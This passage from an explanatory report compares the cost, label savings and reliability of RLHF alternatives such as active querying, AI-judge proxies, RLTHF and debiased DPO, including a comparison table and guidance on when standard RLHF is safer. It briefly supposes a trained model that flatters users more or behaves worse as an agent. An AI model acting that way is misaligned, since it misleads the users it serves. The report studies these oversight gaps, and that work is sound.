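Using the smaller set saved $272 when people did the labelling but only $3.53 when GPT-5.2 did. Having GPT-5.2 label the whole pool of 25,974 comments cost $28, less than the price of 530 human labels. When AI labels are good enough, a developer may as well have the AI label everything and use the selection methods only for human labelling.

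Results from simulated judges may not hold for crowds. In its main experiments, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, used artificial labels that always favoured the attempt with the higher reward. It also tried crowdsourced labels, but notes that these may mix several sets of preferences, which its algorithms, designed for a single annotator, may fit poorly. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is untested on crowds whose members disagree.

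### Reliability side by side

The table compares the main methods. "Gap" means the difference between a baseline and training on the full set of trusted labels or expert scores.

| Method | Human or expert labels saved | Quality kept | Source of the judgements | Over-optimisation measured | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Baseline | Baseline | Live contractors | Yes, on summaries | No, but people rated the outputs |
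| Information-directed exploration | Over 90% | Same win rate | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes, by tracking the win rate | No |
| RLTHF | 93–94% | Slightly higher win rate | Stored labels corrected by a reward model | No | No |
| Human-guided curation (Skywork) | Unknown | Better than earlier reward models | Live annotators with AI tools | Partly, with best-of-n sampling | No |
| Debiased DPO | 80% | 29–55% of the gap closed | Sentiment model or Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | No |
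| Proxy with rubrics | 97–98% | About 35% of the gap | Claude Opus | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned proxy | 67–95% | 80–100% of the gap | Claude Opus | Yes | No |
| Scalable Hybrid Oversight | Unknown | Higher composite score | Expert annotators and stored labels | No | No, because failures went back into training |
| Synthetic data only | 100% | Better at equal cost | Qwen3-32B | Partly, as win rates fell with more data | No |

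The methods that save the most do not produce the best quality. For expert tasks, the strongest result in the table came from fine-tuning on experiment plans, which closed the whole gap with a tenth of the gradings. Applying this result to human experts assumes that they would be as easy to learn from as Claude Opus.

RLTHF was tested more independently than information-directed exploration or either kind of proxy, because the model that scored its policies had not supplied the training labels.

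Some evidence suggests that human-guided curation is robust. When a Skywork reward model picked one of several responses written by a language model, results on questions with known answers kept improving as the number of responses grew, with one exception among the smaller reward models. This is a fairly mild test, though, because selecting from existing responses puts less pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it.

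None of these studies both searched the trained model for unexpected faults and kept the findings out of training. A method could match standard RLHF's win rate with a tenth of the labels and still produce a model that flatters users more or behaves worse as an agent.

### Where standard RLHF remains the safer choice

Standard RLHF is safer when labels are cheap and nobody has tested whether an AI judge or an uncertainty estimate works for the task. Suppose a company wants a customer service model in a language that AI judges handle poorly. It can buy 50,000 random comparisons for $65,000. Buying a tenth as many through active querying would save $58,500, about the cost of the audit in the first example. But the random comparisons would include cases where the reward model is confident and wrong, which active querying tends to skip.

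Randomly chosen comparisons are also easier to reuse. They can fairly test a later reward model or train one with different weaknesses, whereas active querying selects comparisons based on one reward model's uncertainty at the time.

The case for human labels is also strong when the policy may be better than the available judge. Under the conditions that Dorner and colleagues describe, correcting the judge's scores to remove bias can then save at most half of the human labels needed for evaluation. Crowdsourced preferences cost less than expert labels, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions that Zhu and colleagues set for replacing them.

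Standard RLHF can still be unsafe even though people supply the labels. It is safer when developers collect new comparisons during training and have people who supplied none of the training labels evaluate the resulting model.

On expert tasks, this option may not be available. The 100,000 gradings in the second example would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 full-time experts. In a field with only a few suitable people, a developer must either use a proxy with regular expert checks or not train on the task.
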